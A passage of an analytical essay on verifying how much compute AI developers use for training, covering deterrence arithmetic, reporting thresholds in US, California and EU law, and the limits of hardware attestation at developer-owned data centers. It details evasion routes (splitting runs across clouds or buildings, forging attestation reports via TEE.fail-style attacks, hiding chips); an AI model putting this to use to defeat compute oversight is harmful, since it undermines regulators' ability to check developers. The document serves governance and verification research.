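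Licensing works mainly by making the punishment worse. A company that depends on new chips every year has a lot to lose if a regulator can stop the deliveries. The threat is weaker against a company that already has enough chips for the run it wants to hide, because those chips would keep working.

Separation rules are easier to apply to partnerships than to single firms. A government could limit Amazon's stake in Anthropic and leave two functioning companies. To create the same independence at Google or Meta, it would have to split the data centers from the AI developers. That would be a far larger intervention, and the new data center company would still depend on its former parent for most of its business at first.

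### A worked example of deterrence

Heim and colleagues say that regulators will need to consider whether penalties are large enough to deter evasion. For a company that cares only about money, and that keeps its gain even if a regulator catches it, cheating doesn't pay when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

The penalty includes fines, lost contracts and lost access to chips. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the penalty is ten times the gain from a violation, so the chance of detection must exceed 10% to deter one. Suppose also that a cloud provider has a 30% chance of exposing a violation, that a whistleblower and an audit each have a 5% chance, and that these chances are independent.

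The chance that all three miss the violation is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 63%, so the chance of detection is about 37%. The company would expect to lose 3.7 times what it gains by cheating, so it has good reason to obey. Without the provider, the chance that both remaining witnesses miss the violation is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90.2%. Detection falls to about 9.8%, just below the 10% needed to deter cheating, and cheating becomes slightly profitable.

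That narrow failure depends on the assumptions. If the company also had to give up its gain when caught, the required chance of detection would drop to 1 in 11, or about 9.1%, which the whistleblower and audit would just meet. The size of the penalty needed is a more reliable guide. The penalty has to exceed 2.7 times the gain with all three witnesses and 10.3 times the gain without the provider. To make up for the missing provider through whistleblowing alone, a regulator would have to raise the whistleblower's chance of detection from 5% to about 34%.

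A provider with a stake in its customer might fall in between. If the investment cut its chance of exposing a violation from 30% to 10%, the combined chance of detection would be about 19%, and the penalty would have to exceed 5.3 times the gain. An average of this kind could mislead a regulator, because a developer that knows its own provider will stay silent faces only a 9.8% chance of detection, however honest other providers are.

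The witnesses' chances of detecting a violation may also be correlated. Two witnesses who tend to notice the same violations detect fewer between them than two who tend to notice different ones. The table gives the combined chance of detection for the two extremes of correlation and for independence.

| Witnesses | Complete overlap | Independent | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, whistleblower and audit | 30% | 36.8% | 40% |
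| Whistleblower and audit | 5% | 9.8% | 10% |

With these numbers, correlation never reverses the result. The three witnesses together always have more than a 10% chance of catching a violation, while the whistleblower and the audit together have at most a 10% chance. But correlation does affect the penalty required, which has to exceed 20 times the gain if the whistleblower and the audit would catch exactly the same violations.

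Overlap of this kind is likely when witnesses rely on the same records. An auditor who uses only the provider's logs will miss a violation that the provider has removed from them, so one dishonest company can disable two of the three checks. An auditor who also has the chip seller's invoices and the power company's meter readings is more likely to notice the change.

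## Reporting thresholds: what legal texts ask of developers, owners and cloud providers

Whoever holds the records of a training run has little reason to give them to a regulator unless a law requires it. Laws and proposals so far have imposed this duty on companies that train a large model, possess a large cluster, or sell computing to customers. The first two kinds of rule can apply to a developer that trains on its own machines, but the third does not cover that training because no computing is sold.

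Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained reporting triggers for developers, owners and cloud providers in section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, but its text is still the easiest place to see how the three duties fit together. A 2026 order with some similar tasks, Executive Order 14409, expands voluntary oversight of advanced models but does not introduce licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

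### Training a large model

Under the 2023 order, a company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, whether on its own machines or someone else's, had to tell the federal government about its training plans, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, it covers any person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than that amount. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds that the count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. A developer could therefore pretrain a model with 8 × 10^25 operations on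 one company's chips, then use 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning on another's. Neither stage reaches the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds it, and the developer may be the only party that knows both figures.

Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model no later than the model's release. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. Under the California Legislature's text, developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of serious safety incidents and assessments of the risks from using models internally. The text exempts those documents from California's public records law, so state officials can read them but journalists and foreign governments can't demand copies.

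SB 53 does not require developers to publish the number of operations used in training. A developer that believes it is below the threshold can file nothing, leaving the state with no figure to check. Each year the California Department of Technology must review the act for possible revision and consider, among other things, whether its definitions are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

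An outsider can check the revenue part of SB 53's definition against a company's audited accounts. The other part is the number of computing operations used in training, and at a site the developer owns and runs, the figures needed to check that number normally come from the developer.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models. New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, puts its duties on developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving government bodies power to check the claims. It also says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

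California may add stronger checks. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations that would require independent testing and verification at every stage, including training (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, but the governor has already signed bills to create a framework for independent verification organizations and a register of AI auditors. An auditor checking a run during training would need the developer's cooperation whoever owned the data center. If the developer rented its machines, the auditor could also ask the cloud company for the invoices it sent the developer.

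The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also document the model's training computation, training time and known or estimated energy use, and give these to the Commission on request. The developer makes the original estimate of the computation, but a regulator can compare it with the model's size, the chip count and the electricity bill, which makes the EU rule easier to check than California's.

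A company that modifies another developer's model can acquire duties too. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A company could exceed that in its own data center without the original developer knowing.

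China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply instead when a company offers a service to the public. They exempt AI that a company develops without offering it to the public, so a large training run alone does not bring a developer under the measures, whether it rents or owns the data center.

### Possessing a large cluster

The 2023 US order also required companies and individuals that "acquire, develop, or possess" a very large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and could together, in theory, perform 10^20 operations a second for training AI. That is about 101,000 H100 chips, based on the European Commission's figure for the chip's peak speed.

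This duty held regardless of what the machines were doing or for whom. It would have applied before anyone trained a model, which could have given the government a partial map of where very large runs were possible. Such a map helps a verifier with the hardest question, whether hidden machines exist, because an unreported cluster would itself be a violation.

Ownership affects how many companies report. If a developer rents a cluster from a cloud company, the cloud company reports the cluster and the developer reports the model. The government can then ask whether the cluster was big enough to train the model and whether it had time left to train another. If one company owns the cluster and trains the model, it writes both reports and can make them agree.

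Leased sites would have caused arguments about who had to report. In a hall of the Anthropic Direct type, a finance company might acquire the chips, a partner might run the building and Anthropic might decide what the chips compute. The order's three verbs could cover all three companies. Several reports on the same cluster would be useful for comparison, but a company might not file if it assumed that another had.

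In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports under the model and cluster duties. Its draft raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and kept the computing threshold at 10^20 operations a second. The department had not finalized the rule when the president rescinded the order. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act contains a similar duty to report a cluster. This gap matters most for developers that own their data centers. A count of their machines would put an upper limit on what they could have trained, and they have no cloud provider that could supply that limit instead.

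The closest duty now in force is an EU energy rule that is not about AI. Owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report the site's energy use, water use and other efficiency measures each year. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip implied by the SpaceX deal, 500 kilowatts can power about 360 chips. The rule therefore covers facilities hundreds of times smaller than those the US cluster threshold covered, whether they belong to a developer or a cloud company.

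However, a verifier could use a site's annual energy total to rule out very large runs at small sites, but not to find a run at a large one. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 83 million H100 chip-hours, or 116 gigawatt-hours at the same rate. That is about 9% of the roughly 1,240 gigawatt-hours that a site with 101,000 chips running all year would report. The operator would not have to say whether that 9% went to training or to answering customers' questions.

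### Selling computing to a customer

The order's rules for cloud companies applied only to foreign customers. The Commerce Department was to propose regulations requiring a US cloud provider to report when a foreign person used its machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. Until the department chose its own definition, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and its cluster met the 10^20 test.

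Because cloud capacity can pass through several contracts, the order also covered foreign resellers. A US provider had to bar a reseller from offering its services unless the reseller reported the same kind of training runs to it, and the provider then had to pass those reports to the government. Separate regulations were to make resellers verify their customers' identities and keep records of customers' payments and internet addresses.

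A draft rule the Commerce Department published in January 2024 would also have required US providers to check the identities of their foreign customers. Even if finalized, it would have given the government no information about OpenAI or Anthropic renting from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because all five companies are American. Heim and colleagues therefore proposed extending the records to domestic customers that use enough computing to train the most advanced models. They also criticized the order and the draft AI Act for lacking practical means of catching violations, such as random spot checks.

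California came closer to a rule for domestic customers. *SB 1047* would have required anyone operating a cluster of at least 10^20 operations a second to screen customers who used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have had to record each such customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, keep the records for seven years and be able to promptly shut down the machines the customer was using. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 does not include these requirements.

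An operator's duty to screen customers applies only when the operator has customers, as the history of Colossus shows. While xAI trained Grok there, such a duty would not have applied. Once SpaceX rented the machines to Anthropic, it would have had to ask what Anthropic planned to train. If Anthropic left and xAI took the chips back, the duty would no longer apply, although the machines could still carry out the same run.

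The November 2026 US export rule on remote access also depends on who the customers are, and its purpose is not to find out how an American developer trained a model on its own chips.

The table sorts the rules by the event that creates each duty.

| Rule | Event | Who has the duty | Status in December 2026 | Applies if a developer trains on its own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order 14110, models | Training above 10^26 operations | Developer | Rescinded | Yes |
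| US order 14110, clusters | Possessing 10^20 operations a second in one data center | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses it | Rescinded | Yes |
| US order 14110, cloud | A foreign customer's large run | Cloud provider | Rescinded | No |
| California SB 1047, customer checks | A customer using enough computing for a covered model | Cluster operator | Vetoed | No |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations | Developer | In force | Yes |
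| New York RAISE Act | Developing a very large model | Developer | Enacted | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 operations | Developer | In force | Yes |
| EU energy reporting | Running a data center of 500 kilowatts or more | Owner or operator | In force | Yes |

A developer that owns its data center has nearly the same legal duties as one that rents. Only the customer duties disappear, and they are the only duties in the table that make a separate company look at what a developer is doing. A regulator therefore has fewer independent statements to compare with the developer's report.

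### A reportable run in an unreportable cluster

The US order measured models in operations and clusters in operations per second, and the two thresholds did not match. Take a cluster just below 10^20 operations a second, running at 34% utilization for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. It performs

10^20 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

The cluster would pass the model threshold of 10^26 operations after about 34 days and reach more than two and a half times that amount in 90 days. Its owner could therefore complete two reportable runs in that time without having a reportable cluster.

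Colossus was very close to this case when it reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024, while the order was in force. Using the Commission's figure for the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the cluster's peak was 9.89 × 10^19 operations a second, about 1% below the threshold. With 8-bit numbers, the peak roughly doubles, which puts the cluster well above the threshold. The order did not specify a number format, so xAI could have argued that the cluster was above or below the threshold.

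About 38,000 H100s can reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, so any cluster of between 38,000 and 101,000 chips could have carried out a reportable run without being reportable itself. The government would have needed a cluster threshold of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, or roughly 16,000 H100s, to catch a reportable run lasting four months at 60% utilization. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of almost exactly that size.

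The developer still had to report the model, but the mismatch removed the check on the developer's report. The cloud rule had the same weakness because its default definition required both thresholds to be met. A foreign customer could have rented an entire cluster just under 10^20 operations per second and trained a model with 2.6 × 10^26 operations without the provider having to report it. If the US duty on developers also did not apply to that customer, none of the three triggers would have produced a report.

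Splitting a cluster between buildings would also have avoided the reporting requirement, because the threshold applied to machines in a single data center. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each would both have been below it, although together they would have had about 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second. A developer with many sites of its own could split a cluster this way without telling a supplier.

### One run on three clouds

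Suppose a developer splits a training run of just over 10^26 operations evenly among three cloud companies, using all three at the same time. Each company supplies about 12,700 H100s for 90 days and sees about 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

Recording the speed of each customer's cluster, as Heim and colleagues suggest, would not expose a run split among providers in this way. At the same utilization, 12,700 chips would need 270 days to reach 10^26 operations, so each provider would see a large customer that was not on course to cross the threshold during its rental. To detect the run, providers would have to collaborate, as Egan and Heim call for.

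The developer's duty under SB 53 is the same as if it had used one cluster, because the law counts the operations used to train the model. An integrated developer that trained entirely at its own sites would also have to report. Auditing it would be simpler, because one company would hold every job log and the auditor wouldn't have to reconcile three billing systems. But if the company falsified those logs, the auditor would have no outside invoice to check them against, even for a third of the run.

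| | Three clouds | One integrated developer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share any outside provider sees | About 33% | None |
| Who knows the full total | Developer | Developer |
| Can a regulator rebuild the total without the developer? | Yes, by combining the providers' records | Only indirectly, from chip sales, electricity and similar evidence |

With a threshold of 10^25, each provider's share would be more than three times the limit. The lower threshold would be an advantage if cloud companies had to report large customers, but the AI Act puts the reporting duty on the model's developer. At present, the lower threshold helps a European regulator only if the developer reports or somebody else comes forward.

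### Thresholds after Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Some of the models below that threshold had advanced the state of the art, but SB 53's definition does not cover a model below it, wherever the developer trained it. Anthropic would still be a covered developer if any of its models exceeded the threshold, but a rival that had never trained a model above it would have none of the act's duties for large models, even if it built an equally capable one.

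Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also thinks a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals, though only Anthropic's own figures support the efficiency claim.

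The disclosure also shows that the public learns little about a developer's computing just because the developer rents it. Anthropic rents nearly all its computing, so its suppliers hold years of billing records, yet outsiders had commonly overestimated how much it used. In the forum discussion that backslashN started, one commenter had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models were trained with about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing, then lowered the estimate to about 25,000 after the disclosure. Independent suppliers correct such errors only if a law or contract requires them to disclose what they know.

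A fixed threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If developers can achieve the same results with a third of the computation, a threshold of 10^26 operations no longer covers models that would previously have needed up to 3 × 10^26. The same commenter guessed that improvements in 2026 were about that large. On that guess, a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations, so the most capable systems would still need large clusters for now. The estimate is based on public charts and prices, so it is weak evidence for the exact figure, but its direction agrees with Anthropic's account.

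Earlier forecasts pointed to the opposite problem, that too many models would exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise warned that regulators would need to cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Both problems can occur together, because as chips get cheaper, more ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold while the most efficient developers build very capable ones below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models but also miss more of the capable ones.

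A low threshold covers some harmless models, and how much that matters depends on what crossing it triggers. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter that leads to notification and closer examination, with evaluations deciding what safeguards a model needs. Including harmless models would be a much more serious mistake if crossing the threshold automatically required an expensive license. A notification takes little work, so including some harmless models does little harm compared with missing a dangerous one, which favors a low threshold for reporting.

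But a low threshold is harder for outsiders to enforce. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,800 H100s for 90 days and roughly 5 megawatts, compared with 38,000 chips and 53 megawatts for 10^26. Many more buildings could house the smaller run, and satellite images or electricity data would be less likely to reveal it. A cloud company would still know that it had rented out 3,800 chips, but a developer using its own data center could disguise the run among thousands of other jobs. Lowering the threshold therefore makes an independent provider's records more valuable, but no such records exist for developers that train in their own data centers.

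The figure is also a weaker guide to a finished model's abilities than it once was. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would therefore base limits partly on what finished models can do and on how much of the development work AI does. Capability tests apply equally to a model from a private data center and one from a rented cluster. But they can't show how a developer trained the model, and a regulator can test only the models it knows about.

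Dean and Larsen propose a company-wide log that would record details of each job, such as the type of chip and the model involved. With this log, nobody would have to decide which jobs belong to a single run, so a developer could no longer keep work out of the count by splitting a run between clouds or calling part of it an experiment. An auditor could compare a renting developer's total with its suppliers' invoices. For a developer that owns its chips, the auditor would need to start from purchase records and work out how many hours each chip had been available.

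## Hardware attestation: security experiments on machines the prover holds

An auditor who doubts a company's logs can use attestation, the signed reports that chips produce about themselves. Chip companies designed today's attestation systems mainly for customers who rent machines and don't trust the cloud company's software. That design doesn't suit a developer that runs its own site, because the developer can open the servers.

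### How attestation works

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, and Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, describe much the same process:

1. During manufacture, the chip company places a secret in the chip. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the company issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. As the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software it loads. A changed program has a different fingerprint.
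3. The chip signs a report containing these measurements. The report often includes a random number that the verifier has just chosen, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip company's certificates and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

An AI server needs more than one report because its main processor and its GPUs usually come from different companies. On the recent machines described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the Intel processor produces a report on the software, the GPU produces one on itself, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after both reports pass. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the verifier needs reference values from Nvidia to judge the GPU's report. Intel runs a service that checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU's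 evidence to Nvidia, so the verifier relies on both companies.

Attestation also depends on a private key inside the chip staying secret, because anyone who extracts that key can forge reports. Ruiloba Portilla contrasts this with secure boot, in which a chip refuses to run software that the manufacturer hasn't signed. Secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite.

### What a valid report leaves open

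A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. It doesn't show that the program is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, points out. If the developer's training code undercounts its own operations, the chip will still sign a valid report.

Each report also covers only the machine that produced it, so attestation, like a site's logs, can't reveal hidden machines. A developer could supply valid reports from 100,000 chips while training on 38,000 undisclosed ones.

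A standard attestation report also can't show total use, because it describes what the machine loaded at launch and doesn't count operations. A program in the protected area could keep a count and sign it, but the verifier would have to examine that program and make sure the machine ran nothing else between counts. Ruiloba Portilla lists the firmware for this kind of workload check as still missing, and warns that the computing overhead may be prohibitive for large clusters.

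During an attested run, the program can take a fingerprint of a data file, which later lets the developer prove that the run used that exact file. The fingerprint doesn't show where the text came from or whether the developer had permission to use it.

### Who can open the server

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a trusted execution environment lets different companies run a chip, secure it and control the data on it. The table shows who has each of these roles in four cases. It leaves out the maker of the main processor, which is an additional company in some cases.

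| Case | Runs the chip | Secures the AI chip | Controls code and data | Separate companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic renting Nvidia GPUs at Colossus | SpaceX | Nvidia | Anthropic | 3 |
| Anthropic using TPUs in a partner's hall | Partner | Google | Anthropic | 3 |
| Meta training on Nvidia GPUs at its own site | Meta | Nvidia | Meta | 2 |
| Google training on TPUs at its own site | Google | Google | Google | 1 |

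These systems assume that whoever runs the chip may be hostile and may control all the other software on the server, but not that they will physically tamper with the hardware. AMD's design assumes that the host will not attack the hardware, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel and AMD encrypt memory against passive attacks, such as offline memory analysis, but treat active tampering with a running machine as out of scope.

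In a rented cloud, that exclusion does little harm to an outside verifier. The developer is the prover, and it can't open the server. The cloud company can, but Rezabek and colleagues argue that it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it gained by tampering. At a self-operated site, the prover holds the machine, so the verifier has to trust it not to tamper, which is close to what attestation was supposed to avoid.

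Physical possession of the machines matters more here than legal ownership. The company that owns Anthropic's Apollo-financed TPUs probably has no staff near them. In a data hall run by a partner, the partner's employees replace parts, and Anthropic would need their help or permission to tamper with a server. If the lease gives Anthropic's engineers free access to the machines, the hall offers little more protection against tampering than a site Anthropic runs itself.

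Research on attesting AI models makes the same assumption. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes how to attest to properties of operations on large models, using Intel processors and H100 GPUs. Its threat model excludes physical attacks and the swapping of GPUs, both of which the operator of a private site could attempt.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Several academic teams have tested what someone with access to these machines can do.

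| Study | Systems tested | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX, on older servers | Under $1,000 | Extracted a signing key and forged reports |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Under €50 | Extracted protected data |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's GPU attestation | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel reports, extracted keys from an AMD-protected machine and passed Nvidia's check while running unprotected work |
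| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, May 2026 | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP processors | None, software only | Extracted the secret behind the chip's signing keys |

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV are trusted execution environments. The WireTap attack on SGX, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, required physical access to a server and second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The same researchers then extended the work to newer servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They extracted the key from an Intel machine that had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a verifier checking for the latest security updates would have had no warning.

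The GPU result matters most for AI training. Chuang and colleagues used a forged Intel report and a GPU report from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work with no protection. A developer with the same access might be able to give a verifier reports of approved work while its GPUs did something else.

Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and Chuang and colleagues reduced it to less than $1,000. The reduction matters to hobbyists but is trivial for an AI developer, since $170,000 pays for about six minutes of Colossus at the $1.25 billion a month that SpaceX first charged Anthropic. Even the higher price would not deter a company of that size, so the protection has to come from keeping the company away from the hardware.

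AMD and Intel don't treat these physical attacks as flaws they must fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. Intel also indicated to the researchers that a software update can't repair the part of the processor involved, so the weakness will last as long as the affected servers do. Some physical attacks are easier to block. KU Leuven, whose researchers found Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, notes that Intel and AMD released software fixes for the team's 2024 attack, BadRAM.

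*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on physical access alone to distinguish the attacks open to an owner from those open to a tenant. AMD had introduced signing keys tied to the firmware version, so that a machine with old firmware couldn't pass as an updated one. The researchers extracted the root secret behind those keys without any physical attack. Their result covers one older generation of processors, but a flaw of this kind might help a tenant as well as an owner in a bare-metal rental, where the customer controls all the software on the server.

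A verifier can make forgery take more work by demanding a report from a different processor for every server. Sakurai explains that the chip company's certificate ties each signing key to one processor, so a single stolen key can't forge reports for a whole cluster. The 38,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would fill 4,750 servers with eight GPUs each. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes. At that rate, attacking 4,750 servers would take nearly 1,200 hours, or three working weeks for ten technicians.

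A large developer could afford that, but ten technicians would know what they had done. KU Leuven warns that an attacker can use Battering RAM without leaving any trace, so verifiers can't count on finding evidence in the servers afterward. The technicians could still report the attack, so a whistleblower program would remain useful even where attestation had failed.

### Tying a chip to an owner or a building

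Renting doesn't solve the problem by itself. The cloud company's guards protect the verifier only if the verifier can tell which machines they guard, and a standard attestation report contains no evidence of where the machine is. A developer that rents 38,000 chips could also buy one server, extract its key in a private laboratory and present forged reports as if they came from the cloud.

Rezabek and colleagues try to supply this evidence with a second signature. Intel certifies the processor's report through its chain of certificates, and the cloud company certifies a second report from a separate security chip in the same server, or from a software version of one. The verifier checks that both reports came from the same machine. They built a prototype on Google Cloud, and they treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party".

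Other proposals have the owner sign a list of its processors. Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), the signer is an owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager, never Intel. Intel has released free tools to create and check the statements. Sakurai's TEE Anchor works similarly on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. AMD has its own scheme, in which registered cloud companies obtain a special signing key, but Sakurai doubts that other organizations can use the scheme.

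The checks take negligible computing time. Every TEE Anchor operation took less than 10 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, so checking 4,750 servers one after another would take less than a minute. The slower of the two security-chip methods in *Proof of Cloud* takes about 550 milliseconds per server, so checking the same number would take about 44 minutes.

Bronk and colleagues write that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines, and makes the organization responsible for its own physical security. When SpaceX signs for the servers Anthropic rents, the verifier has a statement from someone other than the prover. But if Meta signs for servers at its own site, it is confirming that the prover holds the machines, which is the verifier's concern in the first place.

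An ownership statement can also stay the same while its value to the verifier changes. SpaceX ran Colossus both when xAI trained Grok there and when Anthropic moved in, so the same endorsement would be correct in both periods, but it would come from the prover's own company in the first and from a landlord in the second. At Colossus II, which SpaceX planned to share with customers, the verifier would also need to know who was using each server.

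Old endorsements are another weakness. Endorsements made with Intel's tools last five years by default, and the draft provides no direct way to cancel a single one. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. They also recommend a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identity, whenever it changes owners. TEE Anchor lets the owner cancel a certificate.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's Nitro system included a signature from the operator, but Google's standard Intel and AMD machines did not, although Google was reportedly working on one. Nitro lacks the hardware memory encryption of the other systems, so its customers have to trust Amazon entirely. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's GPU attestation also omits location, and proposes identifying a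 GPU by its timing behavior and its place on the network.

The registry run by the Proof of Cloud Alliance may be the scheme best suited to a self-operated site. As Sakurai describes it, several independent organizations keep a shared list of processors and their locations. Members may have to see a machine in person before they vote to add it, and they can attach tamper-evident radio tags. Sakurai considers this expensive compared with letting each company sign for itself. But when the company is the prover, the extra money pays for an outside inspection of the machine, which self-signing lacks. The members would still need a way to know that nobody had opened the machine since they inspected it.

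### Cameras, seals and guarded rooms

Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes that a secure data center should provide verifiability, meaning that the operator or user can prove claims about the site's configuration and operation to third parties. Attestation already covers some processors, GPUs and network chips. Aarne would extend it to the whole building and combine it with access records and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could view.

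A developer might then prove a fact about a model's general architecture without revealing its parameters, or show a regulator that it was continuously meeting a security requirement. Aarne expects some of the demand to come from customers who want proof that their data is safe. That could matter at rented sites, where the cloud company wants to attract customers. A developer building a private cluster for its own training would have less commercial reason to pay for the extra equipment.

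Physical security at the largest cloud companies is strong. The Ritual engineer's essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centers. These measures stop strangers and make it risky for one dishonest employee to tamper with a server, but they don't prevent tampering by the company that employs the guards. When the prover operates the site itself, the verifier would need its own safeguards, such as cameras whose recordings the prover can't edit, or seals that the verifier's staff inspect.

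Technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts, so a broken seal is weak evidence of cheating unless the verifier can compare it with a reliable repair record. The partner could keep that record at a leased site, but at a private site an outside witness might have to attend repairs, or at least a random sample of them.

Aarne says that much of the technology already exists as separate components but still needs research and, above all, precise standards, because a government can't require a feature that nobody has defined. Ruiloba Portilla, whom Aarne supervised, found no universal attestation protocol across the different trusted execution environments. Commercial versions also generally lack defenses against a well-funded attacker who holds the hardware. If a government required attestation now, it would get useful evidence about rented machines but much weaker evidence about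 machines the prover holds.

### When the developer designs the chip

When a developer buys chips from an outside designer, at least one independent company is involved. To forge a report from an Nvidia GPU, Meta would have to defeat the hardware or get Nvidia's help. A developer that designs its own accelerators may not have to do either. Sakurai writes that the vendor of a trusted execution environment knows either the signing key or the secret behind it. A vendor that is also the prover could use that knowledge to sign a false report without touching a server.

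Google, which trains on its own TPUs, is the clearest case. For Private AI Compute, a service that runs AI models on users' private data, Google says that TPUs from the sixth generation onward offer protection comparable to that of a typical trusted execution environment. It also says that only attested programs run on the trusted machines and that administrators can't access them. These promises are about protecting users' data from Google's staff and from thieves, whereas a verifier of Google's training would need to know whether Google itself had signed something false.

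Google let ten consultants from NCC Group (2025) review parts of the service's design, configuration and source code over 100 person-days. They found a timing weakness that could expose a user's identity under certain conditions, which Google rated as low risk, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). The review shows that a company can open its designs to experts without publishing them. But the consultants worked remotely, so they could not have physically inspected the machines to confirm that they matched the design.

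A TPU gives a verifier better evidence when Anthropic uses it in a partner's data center than when Google uses it in its own. Anthropic controls the code, the partner holds the machine, and Google controls the chip's design, so Anthropic would need to corrupt one of the other two to forge a report. Google owns shares in Anthropic and so is not an ideal witness, but this is still better than Google attesting to its own training runs.

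Independence between the cloud operator and the chip designer may not be enough when the prover is a government. The Ritual engineer calls the scenario speculative but argues that a state could secretly compel both companies to hand over what they hold, and thinks that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep root keys. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese verifier checking a US government claim would have reason to doubt a report that relied on those companies' keys, even if a separate cloud company ran the machines.

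### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

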